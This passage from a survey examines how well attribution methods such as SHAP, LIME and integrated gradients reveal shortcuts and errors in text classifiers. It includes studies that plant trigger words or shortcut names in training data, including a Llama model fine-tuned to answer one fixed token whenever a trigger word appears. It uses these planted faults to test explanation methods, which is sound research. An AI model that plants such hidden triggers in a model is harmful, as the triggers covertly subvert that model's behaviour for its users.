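When the tag was visible and the researchers knew about it, the attributions highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the faulty model's gradient attributions had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the clean model's attributions for the same tagged images scored 0.56, although that model did not use the tag. On the dog photographs, the clean model's gradient attributions matched the ideal map better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore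 not reliable evidence that the model relied on it. All the attribution methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Bastings and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a planted token highly in a classifier that used it, but not in a classifier that ignored it. A method that gives high scores to any rare token would do well on their test and still raise false alarms. An investigator can partly guard against this by applying the method to a second classifier's prediction on the same text, if a classifier trained without the suspected shortcut is available.

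The paper also reports a study in which 200 people used explanations to judge dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants learned in advance about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for a faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
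|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts the user names | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected it. TCAV has an advantage when users know about the shortcuts, because they can name the tag as a concept and test for it directly.

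Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a smaller text study of nine graduate students. They planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and showed each student ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong. The students knew that some words were linked to the labels, but not which ones. They identified 3.7% of the planted words from influential training texts alone, 31.6% from integrated gradients, and 47.0% from a version of training-feature attribution. Nine people are too few to settle which method is best. Even with the strongest explanations and permission to try their own texts on the classifier, the students missed more than half of the planted words.

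*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well very different kinds of explanation do this.

More recent work aims to find possible shortcuts automatically, so that people don't have to guess them. For sound recordings, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) describe such a method in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They collect the segments that best explain a classifier's decisions, describe them with audio-language models, and use a language model to identify the concepts that recur. In datasets with controlled shortcuts, this revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide whether a recurring concept is a shortcut or a legitimate clue. *UNMASK* searches for possible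 shortcuts in the training texts instead of the explanations. A language model reads batches of texts without their labels, proposes patterns that should not matter for the task, and writes each one as a rule that a program can check.

### Do the results hold for newer transformers?

BERT dates from 2018. Most current language models differ from it in that each token can attend only to earlier ones. Two tests from 2025 used models of this kind with faults planted in them.

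Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used weaker and more natural shortcuts in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of the training texts contained planted names, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. When 1% did, the classifier got almost every such review wrong. Accuracy still fell by 4 points even when the names appeared in 0.1% of the texts and matched the label only 80% of the time.

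They then checked whether each method's scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one in the same review. This is a stricter test than looking for the planted name near the top, because a method that gives high scores to all names would fail. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, both did better than integrated gradients at every shortcut frequency they tried. LIME used 3,000 forward passes, while head-based token attribution needs one.

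Eshuijs and colleagues' method selects the attention heads whose output most strongly favours one label over the other. Within those heads, it multiplies the attention on each token by the effect of that token's vector on the two labels, which adds information about the output that plain attention weights lack. But they designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names, so the comparison favours it. They also warn that it could highlight a full stop at the end of a sentence if the model has gathered information about the whole sentence there.

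In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in Llama 3.2 1B by fine-tuning it to answer any prompt containing a trigger word with one fixed token, and to respond normally otherwise. The task is text generation rather than classification, but the model still has to detect a single word. They measured the share of total attribution that went to the trigger in two versions of the model, one that responded to it very reliably and one that did so less reliably.

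| Method | More reliable model | Less reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but every method failed on the less reliable model. The fault in the more reliable model suits occlusion perfectly because removing one word removes the whole cause. Occlusion would probably have missed the fault if there had been two redundant triggers. Despite its low figure, LIME may have ranked the trigger first and spread the rest of its scores over many other words, which would have counted as a success in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. Lee and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients did badly because of the artificial inputs along its path.

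LIME did better than integrated gradients in both of these tests, as it did on BERT. Neither test included the gradient norm, so they don't show whether its lead on BERT carries over. It may not, because the gradient norm did poorly on Llama in the verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares methods on the larger Llama 3.1 8B by removing and restoring the top-scoring tokens. On film reviews, plain gradients had a combined score of only 0.06, while integrated gradients had 11.12. Neither of these last two experiments used a planted fault, so a low score could also reflect how the experiment measured success.

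Developers can test whether these rankings hold for their own classifier. They can plant the kind of shortcut they suspect in a copy of the training data, train the same architecture on it, and see which method finds the shortcut. Training one extra classifier takes little compute for models of BERT's size. The experiments by Bastings and colleagues took 35 hours in total on Google's specialised processors.

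## What do explanations show about texts that classifiers get wrong?

Investigators don't know in advance why a classifier makes a mistake on real data, so they usually explain a set of misclassified texts, look for recurring words, and infer what went wrong. Researchers have done this for toxic comments, biased news sentences and medical abstracts, mostly with SHAP. They found recognisable patterns, but these were often based on few texts, and some have other possible causes.

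Accuracy can hide how many errors there are to explain. Dhara and Sheth fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20,000 reader comments from news sites, taken from the Civil Comments dataset, and tested it on another 4,000. Its accuracy was 0.94, but only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so labeling every comment harmless would have given an accuracy of 0.92.

| Gold label | Classifier's label: toxic | Classifier's label: harmless |
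|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 | 120 |
| Harmless | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were harmless, which gives an F1 score of 0.62 on the toxic class. Dhara and Sheth take the similar numbers of false positives (118) and false negatives (120) as a sign that the classifier favors neither class. However, its error rates are very different, at 3% for harmless comments and 38% for toxic ones.

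### False alarms

In comments that the classifier wrongly called toxic, SHAP sometimes gave most of the weight to a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. One such comment mocks "Lady" Hillary for looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Dhara and Sheth conclude that the classifier relies too heavily on single triggers. But SHAP also gave most of the weight to a few insults in comments that the classifier correctly called toxic, so this pattern does not distinguish wrong classifications from correct ones.

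Integrated gradients spread the scores over more words, which Dhara and Sheth consider more sensitive to context but harder to read. The spread could also be noise, since integrated gradients often ranked other tokens above the true cause when researchers planted a one-word fault. Dhara and Sheth print integrated-gradients scores for only one comment, which the classifier correctly called harmless with a probability of 0.997. The three highest-scoring tokens are "away", "war" and "to". In their summary table, they describe the scores as concentrated on an isolated cue for false positives and as weak and diffuse for false negatives, but they don't say which method produced each pattern. The study therefore offers little evidence about how the two methods differ on errors.

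*Explaining News Bias Detection* compared false positives with correct predictions more systematically. It applied SHAP to two transformers that label news sentences as biased or not: bias-detector, which was built for this task, and DA-RoBERTa, which had extra pretraining on related text. The test sentences came from BABE, a dataset labelled by experts. For each model, the paper explained 100 true positives, 100 true negatives and all the false positives (37 for bias-detector and 12 for DA-RoBERTa).

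The same words often drove both right and wrong predictions. In bias-detector, "illegal" had an average score of 0.35 in correct detections and 0.14 in false alarms. In DA-RoBERTa, "claims" scored 0.21 in false alarms, while "claimed" and "claiming" supported correct detections. A word that pushes both groups towards "biased" cannot by itself explain why one group is wrong, so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence or from the gold label. The averages are also uncertain, because "illegal" may occur in only one or two of the 37 sentences.

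Bias-detector's word scores were larger on average in its false positives (0.035) than in its correct detections. DA-RoBERTa's were smaller in its false positives, averaging 0.022. The paper concludes that bias-detector finds strong but misleading evidence in neutral sentences. However, the averages ignore the scores' signs, so words that counted against "biased", such as "said" and "Tuesday", also made the evidence look stronger.

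Sentence length could also affect the averages. If the scores in a sentence are all positive and add up to 0.5, they average 0.05 over 10 words but only 0.02 over 25. Bias-detector's false positives could have larger average scores simply because they are shorter. The paper is also inconsistent about which words dominate these false positives. Its main text reports evaluative language, much as in the correct detections, while its appendix reports function words and words about time.

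In a much larger study, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited the 2024 versions of commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. They could only query these services, so they computed SHAP scores by masking tokens. This took more than a million queries, and the two slowest services needed two weeks of continuous requests.

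Names of social groups ranked high in the false positives. For OpenAI's service, the five strongest groups of words on one dataset included "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Hartmann and colleagues then read a random 5% of the errors (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives) and gave each a likely reason. Neutral sentences that mention a group accounted for 6% to 27% of the false positives, depending on the service, and other descriptive statements for 9% to 35%. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful remarks and often repeats their wording, accounted for 6% to 9%.

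This is better evidence than a handful of examples, but the coders looked at the words SHAP highlighted when they assigned reasons for the errors. If SHAP highlighted only the group's name in a neutral sentence, they coded the error as bias against that group. The percentages therefore show how often the SHAP scores fitted each description, and they depend on those scores being faithful.

### Missed cases

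False negatives are harder to explain with token scores. Dhara and Sheth describe the scores for missed toxic comments as weak and diffuse, and infer that the classifier does not pick up subtle toxicity. But the scores are weak partly because SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the comment and its output for a blank text. If the classifier gives a missed comment a toxic probability of 0.10 and the blank text 0.04, the scores add up to 0.06.

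A harmless comment with the same probability would have the same total, so the weak scores add no information beyond the classifier's prediction of "harmless". To learn about the missed comments, the investigator would have to compare them with harmless comments that got similar probabilities. Dhara and Sheth's comparison covers correct detections and both types of error, but it includes only one printed example of a correct rejection.

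A small total is more informative when it is the sum of large scores that cancel. Suppose a missed comment has a score of +0.40 for an insult and −0.34 for a compliment. The classifier responded to the insult, but the compliment cancelled most of its effect. Hartmann and colleagues found some errors of this type. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped push hateful texts below the threshold, and the coders named a positive word as the reason for 4% to 9% of the false negatives. They attributed far more, 19% to 28%, to implicit hate, in which no single word is hateful. There, the coders had to work out from the meaning of the text what the classifier had missed.

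*Explaining News Bias Detection* explained no false negatives, although they were more common than false positives. Its precision and recall figures imply that bias-detector missed 111 biased sentences and DA-RoBERTa missed 165. The study therefore explained a quarter of bias-detector's 148 errors and 7% of DA-RoBERTa's 177.

The omission also affects how the two models compare. The paper reports false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, but these are the shares of false positives among the explained sentences. As shares of all the unbiased test sentences, the rates are about 8.4% and 2.7%. DA-RoBERTa does produce fewer false positives. The paper supports this with a significance test (p = 0.017), but the test compares total errors, of which DA-RoBERTa made more.

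### Medical abstracts and a vague category

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues studied a classifier with a very uneven error rate. They used DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, to sort medical abstracts into five categories without training it on the task. The model estimates whether an abstract implies a description such as "cardiovascular disorder affecting the heart or blood vessels". It averages the results over five descriptions per category and picks the highest-scoring category. They tested it on 1,000 abstracts from each category.

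They then chose one correctly classified abstract per category and explained it with SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and attention × gradient. Attention × gradient multiplies each token's attention weight in the final layer by the gradient for that weight. They took each method's 20 highest-scoring tokens and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 20 distinct tokens that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33.

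| Category | Recall over 1,000 abstracts | Average agreement, one abstract | Closest pair of methods | Furthest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 85.7% | 0.34 | SHAP and occlusion, 0.50 | LIME and gradient × input, 0.19 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.28 | SHAP and LIME, 0.53 | SHAP and attention × gradient, 0.15 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.30 | Gradient × input and attention × gradient, 0.47 | SHAP and occlusion, 0.11 |
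| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 | LIME and occlusion, 0.38 | SHAP and attention × gradient, 0.11 |
| General pathological conditions | 6.0% | 0.17 | Gradient × input and occlusion, 0.29 | LIME and occlusion, 0.04 |

All five methods selected "metastatic" in the tumour abstract and "liver" in the digestive one. In the general abstract, no token was selected by all five. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that the methods agree less when the classifier is uncertain, and that low agreement could serve as a warning about a prediction.

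The order of the categories roughly fits, but the comparison does not show that low agreement between the methods signals an error. The recall figures come from 1,000 abstracts per category, and the agreement figures from only one. More importantly, the classifier labelled all five of those abstracts correctly, including the one with the lowest agreement in the study. The researchers used only SHAP on the misclassified abstracts, so nobody knows whether the methods would have agreed less on them.

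They also report that related methods agree most. SHAP and LIME have the highest average agreement, 0.31, followed by the two methods that use gradients, at 0.30. But gradient × input and occlusion average 0.29, and a different pair comes first in every category. Without the cardiovascular abstract, the average for SHAP and LIME would fall to 0.26. The lowest average, 0.19 for SHAP and attention × gradient, stands out a little more.

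To study errors, the researchers inspected five misclassified abstracts from the general category, where the classifier got 940 of 1,000 wrong and labelled 326 of those as neoplasms.

| Subject of the abstract | Predicted category | Highest-scoring tokens | Pattern assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring in chronic kidney disease | Cardiovascular | "hemodynamic", "atherosclerosis", "glomerular" | Semantic overlap |
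| Cells infected with a papillomavirus turning malignant | Neoplasms | "malignancy", "tumor", "carcinoma" | Lexical hypersensitivity |
| Bleeding in patients with kidney failure | Cardiovascular | "pressure", "blood" | Semantic overlap |
| Streptococcal throat infection | Neoplasms | "it", "diagnose" | Loss of attribution coherence |
| Safety of outpatient lung biopsy | Neoplasms | "biopsy" | Lexical hypersensitivity |

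In semantic overlap, the abstract shares vocabulary with another category. In lexical hypersensitivity, one or a few strong terms dominate. In the third pattern, the scores fall on words with no medical content. These patterns are useful for describing the five cases, but Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues call them systemic failure mechanisms of this kind of classifier. Five abstracts are too few to show how common the patterns are, or whether others exist.

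The scores for the throat infection are especially hard to interpret. The classifier may have responded to "it" and "diagnose", or the scores may be sampling noise, because SHAP used 1,000 altered copies of a long abstract and no word stood out. Running SHAP again with other random seeds would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers used a single fixed seed.

A simpler possible cause of most of the 940 errors is that the general category's score is too low on nearly every abstract. The category's descriptions include "systemic medical problem without a clearly dominant organ system". An abstract rarely contains words that support such a description, whereas "biopsy" or "blood" can support another category's description. The reported explanations would not reveal this problem because they concern the predicted category. A more direct check would be to explain the general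 category's score as well, or to rewrite its descriptions and run the classifier again.

The fifth category's name may not match what the original annotators meant by it. According to *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (2022), which introduced the dataset, the original annotations were only numbers, and the dataset's creators added descriptive names later. The classifier relied entirely on descriptions based on those names. If the annotators used the fifth category differently, for example for texts that fit nowhere else, some of the apparent errors result from a mismatch between the added name and the annotators' use of the number.

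### When the gold label is the problem

The papillomavirus abstract shows how a doubtful label can be mistaken for a fault in the classifier. Its gold label is "general pathological conditions", but the text describes cells becoming malignant, and Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues write that the model identified the correct label. They still list the case as an error and as evidence of hypersensitivity. "Malignancy", "tumor" and "carcinoma" are good reasons to choose neoplasms, so the explanation does not indicate a fault.

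Such cases are common among the texts that are hardest for classifiers. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on one set of Amazon product reviews and two sets of film reviews. They gave BERT's vectors to four other strong classifiers and kept only the reviews that all five systems got wrong. Eight people with backgrounds in computer science or linguistics then judged 60 of these reviews from each dataset, with four people per review.

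| Dataset | Classifier at fault | Gold label at fault | No agreement or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 50% | 33% | About 16% |
| PangMovie film reviews | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| VaderMovie film reviews | Almost 80% | 7% | 15% |

One Amazon review labeled positive reads "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months". The labels come from customers' star ratings, with four or five stars counted as positive. The customer may have clicked the wrong number of stars, or may have liked the rope until it broke. In the second case the rating is sincere, but a classifier cannot predict it from the text alone.

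Another major cause of errors was ambiguity, where a review mixed praise and criticism and neither was clearly stronger, such as "Expensive but won't oxidize metal. Maybe better than soap". Ambiguous reviews made up 30% of the Amazon errors according to the results, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 40%. Sarcasm, as in "Final verdict: you've seen it all before", accounted for more than 23% of errors in film reviews but was almost absent from the product reviews.

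Wrong labels are also hard to distinguish from ambiguous texts. The judges blamed the gold label for errors on 20 Amazon reviews, but agreed on "incorrect label" as the reason for only 13. For many of the remaining errors, they thought the text contained enough evidence but the classifier had misinterpreted it. In the Amazon reviews, over half of these misinterpretations involved comparisons or contrasts, such as a clause with "but". In VaderMovie, a third required knowledge about a director, film or event.

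These figures reveal more about the texts than about the classifiers. De Andrade and colleagues did not compute attributions for the errors. Instead, judges saw a review and both labels, and chose the reason that seemed most likely. Their high agreement shows that people read the reviews alike, but BERT might have failed for a different reason. The judges also knew that the two labels conflicted, which may have made them more willing to find fault with one. Asking them to label the reviews without seeing either label would have been a stricter test.

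The selection of texts has a similar limit. All five systems used vectors from the same fine-tuned BERT, so their errors are not independent. If BERT had learned a shortcut, the other four classifiers could easily have inherited it, and the texts misclassified because of it would look hard. Testing a separately trained model on the same reviews would help to distinguish hard texts from faults in BERT.

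Still, the result agrees with other evidence. Barnes and colleagues judged about a quarter of their hard sentences to have an incorrect gold label. In the moderation audit, Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with the gold label for 2% to 13% of the false positives and 7% to 12% of the false negatives, depending on the service. They were unsure about a further 9% to 17% of the false positives and 12% to 18% of the false negatives, either because the text lacked context or because they could not tell why the service had failed. Gold labels are therefore worth rechecking before explaining a set of errors, so that investigators don't spend time explaining predictions that were correct.

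### From a highlighted word to a cause

The next table shows how many errors the attribution studies had available and how many they explained. It includes *PedagoSense* (2026), which used LIME to explain why BERT misidentified teaching strategies in dialogues.

| Study | Errors available | Errors explained | Correct predictions explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhara and Sheth | 238 | Not stated | A few examples |
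| *Explaining News Bias Detection*, bias-detector | 148 | 37 | 200 |
| *Explaining News Bias Detection*, DA-RoBERTa | 177 | 12 | 200 |
| Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues | 1,729 | 5 | 5 |
| Hartmann and colleagues | About 40,000 | All, with about 2,000 read by people | None |
| *PedagoSense* | 5 | 5 | None |

How researchers choose errors to examine matters as much as how many they choose. Dhara and Sheth selected examples partly by the classifier's confidence, to avoid comments near the decision threshold. This is reasonable for finding systematic faults, but it leaves out cases where ambiguity and doubtful labels are probably more common. Their examples cannot show what share of the 238 errors comes from trigger words.

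Looking only at errors can also make a useful word seem harmful. Suppose 100 abstracts mention "biopsy", 80 of them are about cancer, and the classifier labels all 100 as neoplasms because of that word. The word leads to the right label in 80% of cases, but an investigator who reads only the 20 errors will see it highlighted every time and could easily conclude that it misleads the classifier. The investigator also needs to know how often the word leads to a correct prediction.

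*PedagoSense* explains only five dialogues that BERT misclassified and none that it classified correctly. The word "great" had a large positive score in the misclassified dialogues, and the paper suggests that BERT relies too much on a few prominent words. Without correct predictions for comparison, we can't tell whether "great" is an equally strong cue in dialogues that BERT classified correctly.

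A better design compares all four outcomes: correct detections, correct rejections, false positives and false negatives. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) does this for a random forest that detects machine-written text using statistics such as the number of paragraphs and how well a text compresses, so the results do not carry over to transformers. After SHAP identified these two features as the most important, the paper compared their averages across the outcomes for 10,000 texts, including 2,753 false positives and 139 false negatives. The same comparison works for a word in a transformer's input. If "illegal" is equally common and scores equally high in right and wrong detections, the investigator has to look for another difference between them.

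Even a good comparison does not show whether the word changed the label. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues write that "biopsy" flips the prediction to neoplasms, but they did not remove or replace the word. Although its SHAP score is high, the output for neoplasms could fall without "biopsy" and still be the highest, so the label would stay the same. The abstract also concerns the lungs and a surgical procedure, and the words for these could be enough to produce the label on their own.

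The toxicity and news-bias studies did not edit the highlighted words either, but Hartmann and colleagues separately tested the effect of swapping the names of marginalised groups for those of dominant ones. The services' hate scores were 0.24 higher on average for "gay", which supports the SHAP results. They had expected a large effect for Google's service because of its false positive rate on texts about Muslims, but the swap did not show one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives. Researchers who rely on error rates or highlights can therefore suspect the wrong word even when they have identified the right topic.

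### Evaluations that leave errors out

Many evaluations of explanation methods, including the tests of ExpNet and LIME-LLM and the verb-agreement comparison by Arras and colleagues, leave out misclassified texts. Mihaila excluded errors from the ExpNet test to explain the classifier's real decision-making rather than its error patterns. But errors are also real decisions, and often the ones a developer wants explained. ExpNet can still produce scores for errors, but the test did not measure the quality of those scores.

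Tests of plausibility make sense only for texts the classifier labels correctly, because annotators mark reasons for the gold label, not for the wrong one. Suppose a review says "dull plot, lovely music", its gold label is negative, and the annotators marked "dull". If the classifier predicts positive because of "lovely", a faithful explanation will highlight "lovely" and lose points.

Masking tests of faithfulness need no human annotations, so this reason does not apply to them. Reporting results separately for errors and correct predictions would show whether a method works less well on errors, whereas a single average will mostly reflect correct predictions. In Dhara and Sheth's test set, for example, errors make up only 6% of the comments.

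*Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection* (2026) also left errors out of its LIME analysis, which measured how much text classifiers rely on the 102 keywords that had helped to label its tweets. It then tested this reliance directly by removing the keywords from the tweets and measuring accuracy again. One recurrent network with attention fell to nearly random performance. The LIME results still cannot show whether the keywords also caused the errors.

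Evaluating explanation methods on correct predictions may favour some methods over others. Correctly classified texts often contain clear evidence for one label, such as "metastatic" in a tumour abstract, which several methods can find. Misclassified texts are more likely to contain conflicting evidence, which puts methods that give unsigned scores, such as the gradient norm, at a disadvantage. Developers who want to explain errors should therefore be cautious about choosing a method from a ranking based only on correct predictions.

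## How much do explanations change with the method, the model and the task?

An explanation of a mistake can change when an investigator switches methods, retrains the classifier or rewords the text. Some of these changes are informative, because two classifiers can get the same text wrong for different reasons. Others come from random sampling or a poor approximation. Most studies of this variation do not report results for mistakes separately, so their figures describe a classifier's predictions in general.

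### Agreement between methods

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate SHAP, with Grad-SHAP building on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. They explained the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and of a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained 500 test texts per trained model.

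To measure agreement, they used Kendall's τ, which checks whether two methods put each pair of tokens in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A τ of 0.1 means the methods agree on the order of 55% of the pairs. The table shows results for SST-2 (the film-review sentences) and SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

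| Methods compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

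On DistilBERT, only two pairs of methods agreed even moderately on any dataset: integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP, and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. No other pair scored above 0.29. The attribution methods agreed much better on the BiLSTM, especially for film reviews. Attention agreed poorly with every other method on both models.

Low values of τ can exaggerate the disagreement, because most pairs of tokens in a text are pairs of unimportant ones. Suppose two methods agree completely on the top three tokens of a 20-token sentence but order the other 17 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 136 contain only unimportant tokens, so τ averages 54/190, or 0.28. If they agree in the same way on the top five tokens of a 200-token review, τ averages 0.05. Neely and colleagues give the example "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Nearly all the methods highlight "technically",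 and their heatmaps look alike, but the average τ is 0.01.

Comparing only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but agreement was also low in the medical study, which did so.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports a similar contrast between methods, but only as a qualitative judgment. Kancharla applied integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP to one DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2. Integrated gradients looked the most stable and picked out words that express sentiment. Attention rollout often favored punctuation and the classification token, and SHAP's scores changed with its settings. Kancharla gave no agreement or faithfulness scores, and judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction.

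### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Some researchers have treated agreement with established attribution methods as evidence that attention weights are faithful. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes a single ideal ranking exists and that the established methods have already found it. Their DistilBERT results make this assumption hard to believe because the established methods did not agree with one another.

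Methods can also agree because they have the same weakness. For example, when two words are redundant, gradient × input and occlusion can both give each word a score of 0, while integrated gradients gives them nonzero scores. In a majority vote among the three methods, neither word would count as important, although together they produce the whole output.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can define importance differently. This is why occlusion and Shapley values gave "hardly" opposite signs in "hardly funny". Methods can also treat signs differently. Attention weights have no signs, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class may rank near the top by attention and at the bottom by signed scores.

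Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but on the same film-review task their τ is 0.81 for the BiLSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT. At least one of them probably approximates SHAP values badly in a transformer. Sampling may also contribute, since Grad-SHAP estimates gradients at random points. Running it twice on the same text would show how much.

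Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, so using it to choose a method for studying mistakes is risky.

### Training the same classifier again

Developers usually train a classifier from a random starting point, so repeating the training gives a slightly different classifier. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects explanations in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They used 16 combinations of model and dataset, pairing BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each with four datasets (financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB film reviews, and biographies labelled by profession).

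For each combination, Zafar and colleagues trained two classifiers that differed only in the initial weights of the layers on top of the pretrained transformer. The two classifiers gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. Using only those texts, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index between the top 25% of tokens in one classifier's explanation and the top 25% in the other's.

They also compared the first classifier with one they called untrained, in which they reset only the layers on top of the transformer and kept the transformer's own weights. If an explanation reflects what the classifier learned, it should change more between these two than between two trained classifiers.

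| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and "untrained" classifier | Combinations where the two figures differ by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

Two lists of five tokens that share four have a Jaccard index of 0.67, while two random selections of a quarter of the tokens average about 0.14. Two trained classifiers therefore shared most of their top tokens, but a change in one or two out of five would not be unusual. An investigator who used integrated gradients to explain a mistake could easily see a different word near the top after retraining.

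Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods fail this test. They rely on the axiom of implementation invariance, but it applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Two classifiers that agree on nearly all test labels can still respond differently to a masked text, and a faithful method should show this. The differences between their explanations may therefore reflect real differences between the classifiers.

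The comparison with the "untrained" classifier is more troubling for gradient norms, because replacing the trained top layers with random ones changed the top tokens no more than retraining did. One possible reason is that the gradient norm mainly picks out tokens that the transformer itself responds to strongly, whatever the layers on top do with its output. Another is that the L2 norm, which Zafar and colleagues used for all the gradient methods, hides whether a token supports or opposes a class. Kernel SHAP's scores have signs, so random top layers can reorder its tokens by reversing their effects.

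Although the gradient norm succeeded in finding planted shortcuts in BERT, a high gradient norm for some other word may therefore be weak evidence of what the classifier learned from its training labels. Kernel SHAP did better in this respect, except for RoBERTa on IMDB, where its overlap was higher between the trained and "untrained" classifiers (0.85) than between the two trained ones (0.50).

The overlap also depended on the architecture. Averaged over the four datasets, the overlap between two trained classifiers' integrated gradients explanations was 0.40 for RoBERTa, 0.53 for BERT, 0.59 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.74 for DistilBERT. For Kernel SHAP, it ranged only from 0.60 to 0.70. RoBERTa's explanations thus looked unstable with integrated gradients but fairly stable with Kernel SHAP.

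Zafar and colleagues also measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with the unknown-word token until the label changed. On SST-2 with BERT, they had to replace 61% of the tokens when the order was random, 50% when they ranked tokens by gradient norm, 38% by integrated gradients and 22% by Kernel SHAP. Every method also beat random scores on the "untrained" classifier, which Zafar and colleagues count as a second failure.

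That judgment seems too harsh. A classifier with random top layers still computes its labels from the text, and a faithful method should find the words that determine them. But the result shows that beating random scores in a masking test is weak evidence that an explanation reflects what the classifier learned. Zafar and colleagues sensibly recommend running the same test on an untrained model for comparison.

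### One hundred classifiers for French news

With only two trained classifiers per combination, it is hard to say how much explanations typically vary. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model with RoBERTa's architecture, 100 times to distinguish news from opinion articles. All 100 classifiers used the same 8,000 training texts and settings, and the random seed changed only the order of the texts.

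They explained the classifiers' predictions on ten excerpts, five of each kind. They chose layer-wise relevance propagation because it always gives the same scores for the same classifier and text, so any difference between two explanations came from training.

Similarity was measured by correlating each classifier's word scores with the average of the other classifiers' scores, then averaging the results. It levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion once enough words were included. It was much lower when only each classifier's highest-scoring word was kept.

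These figures overstate the agreement between any two classifiers, because averaging 99 explanations removes much of their individual variation. If all pairs agree equally well, the correlation between two classifiers is roughly the square of the reported figure, which would be 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion. A developer could therefore get rather different explanation scores for the same opinion article from two trained classifiers, even if both label it correctly.

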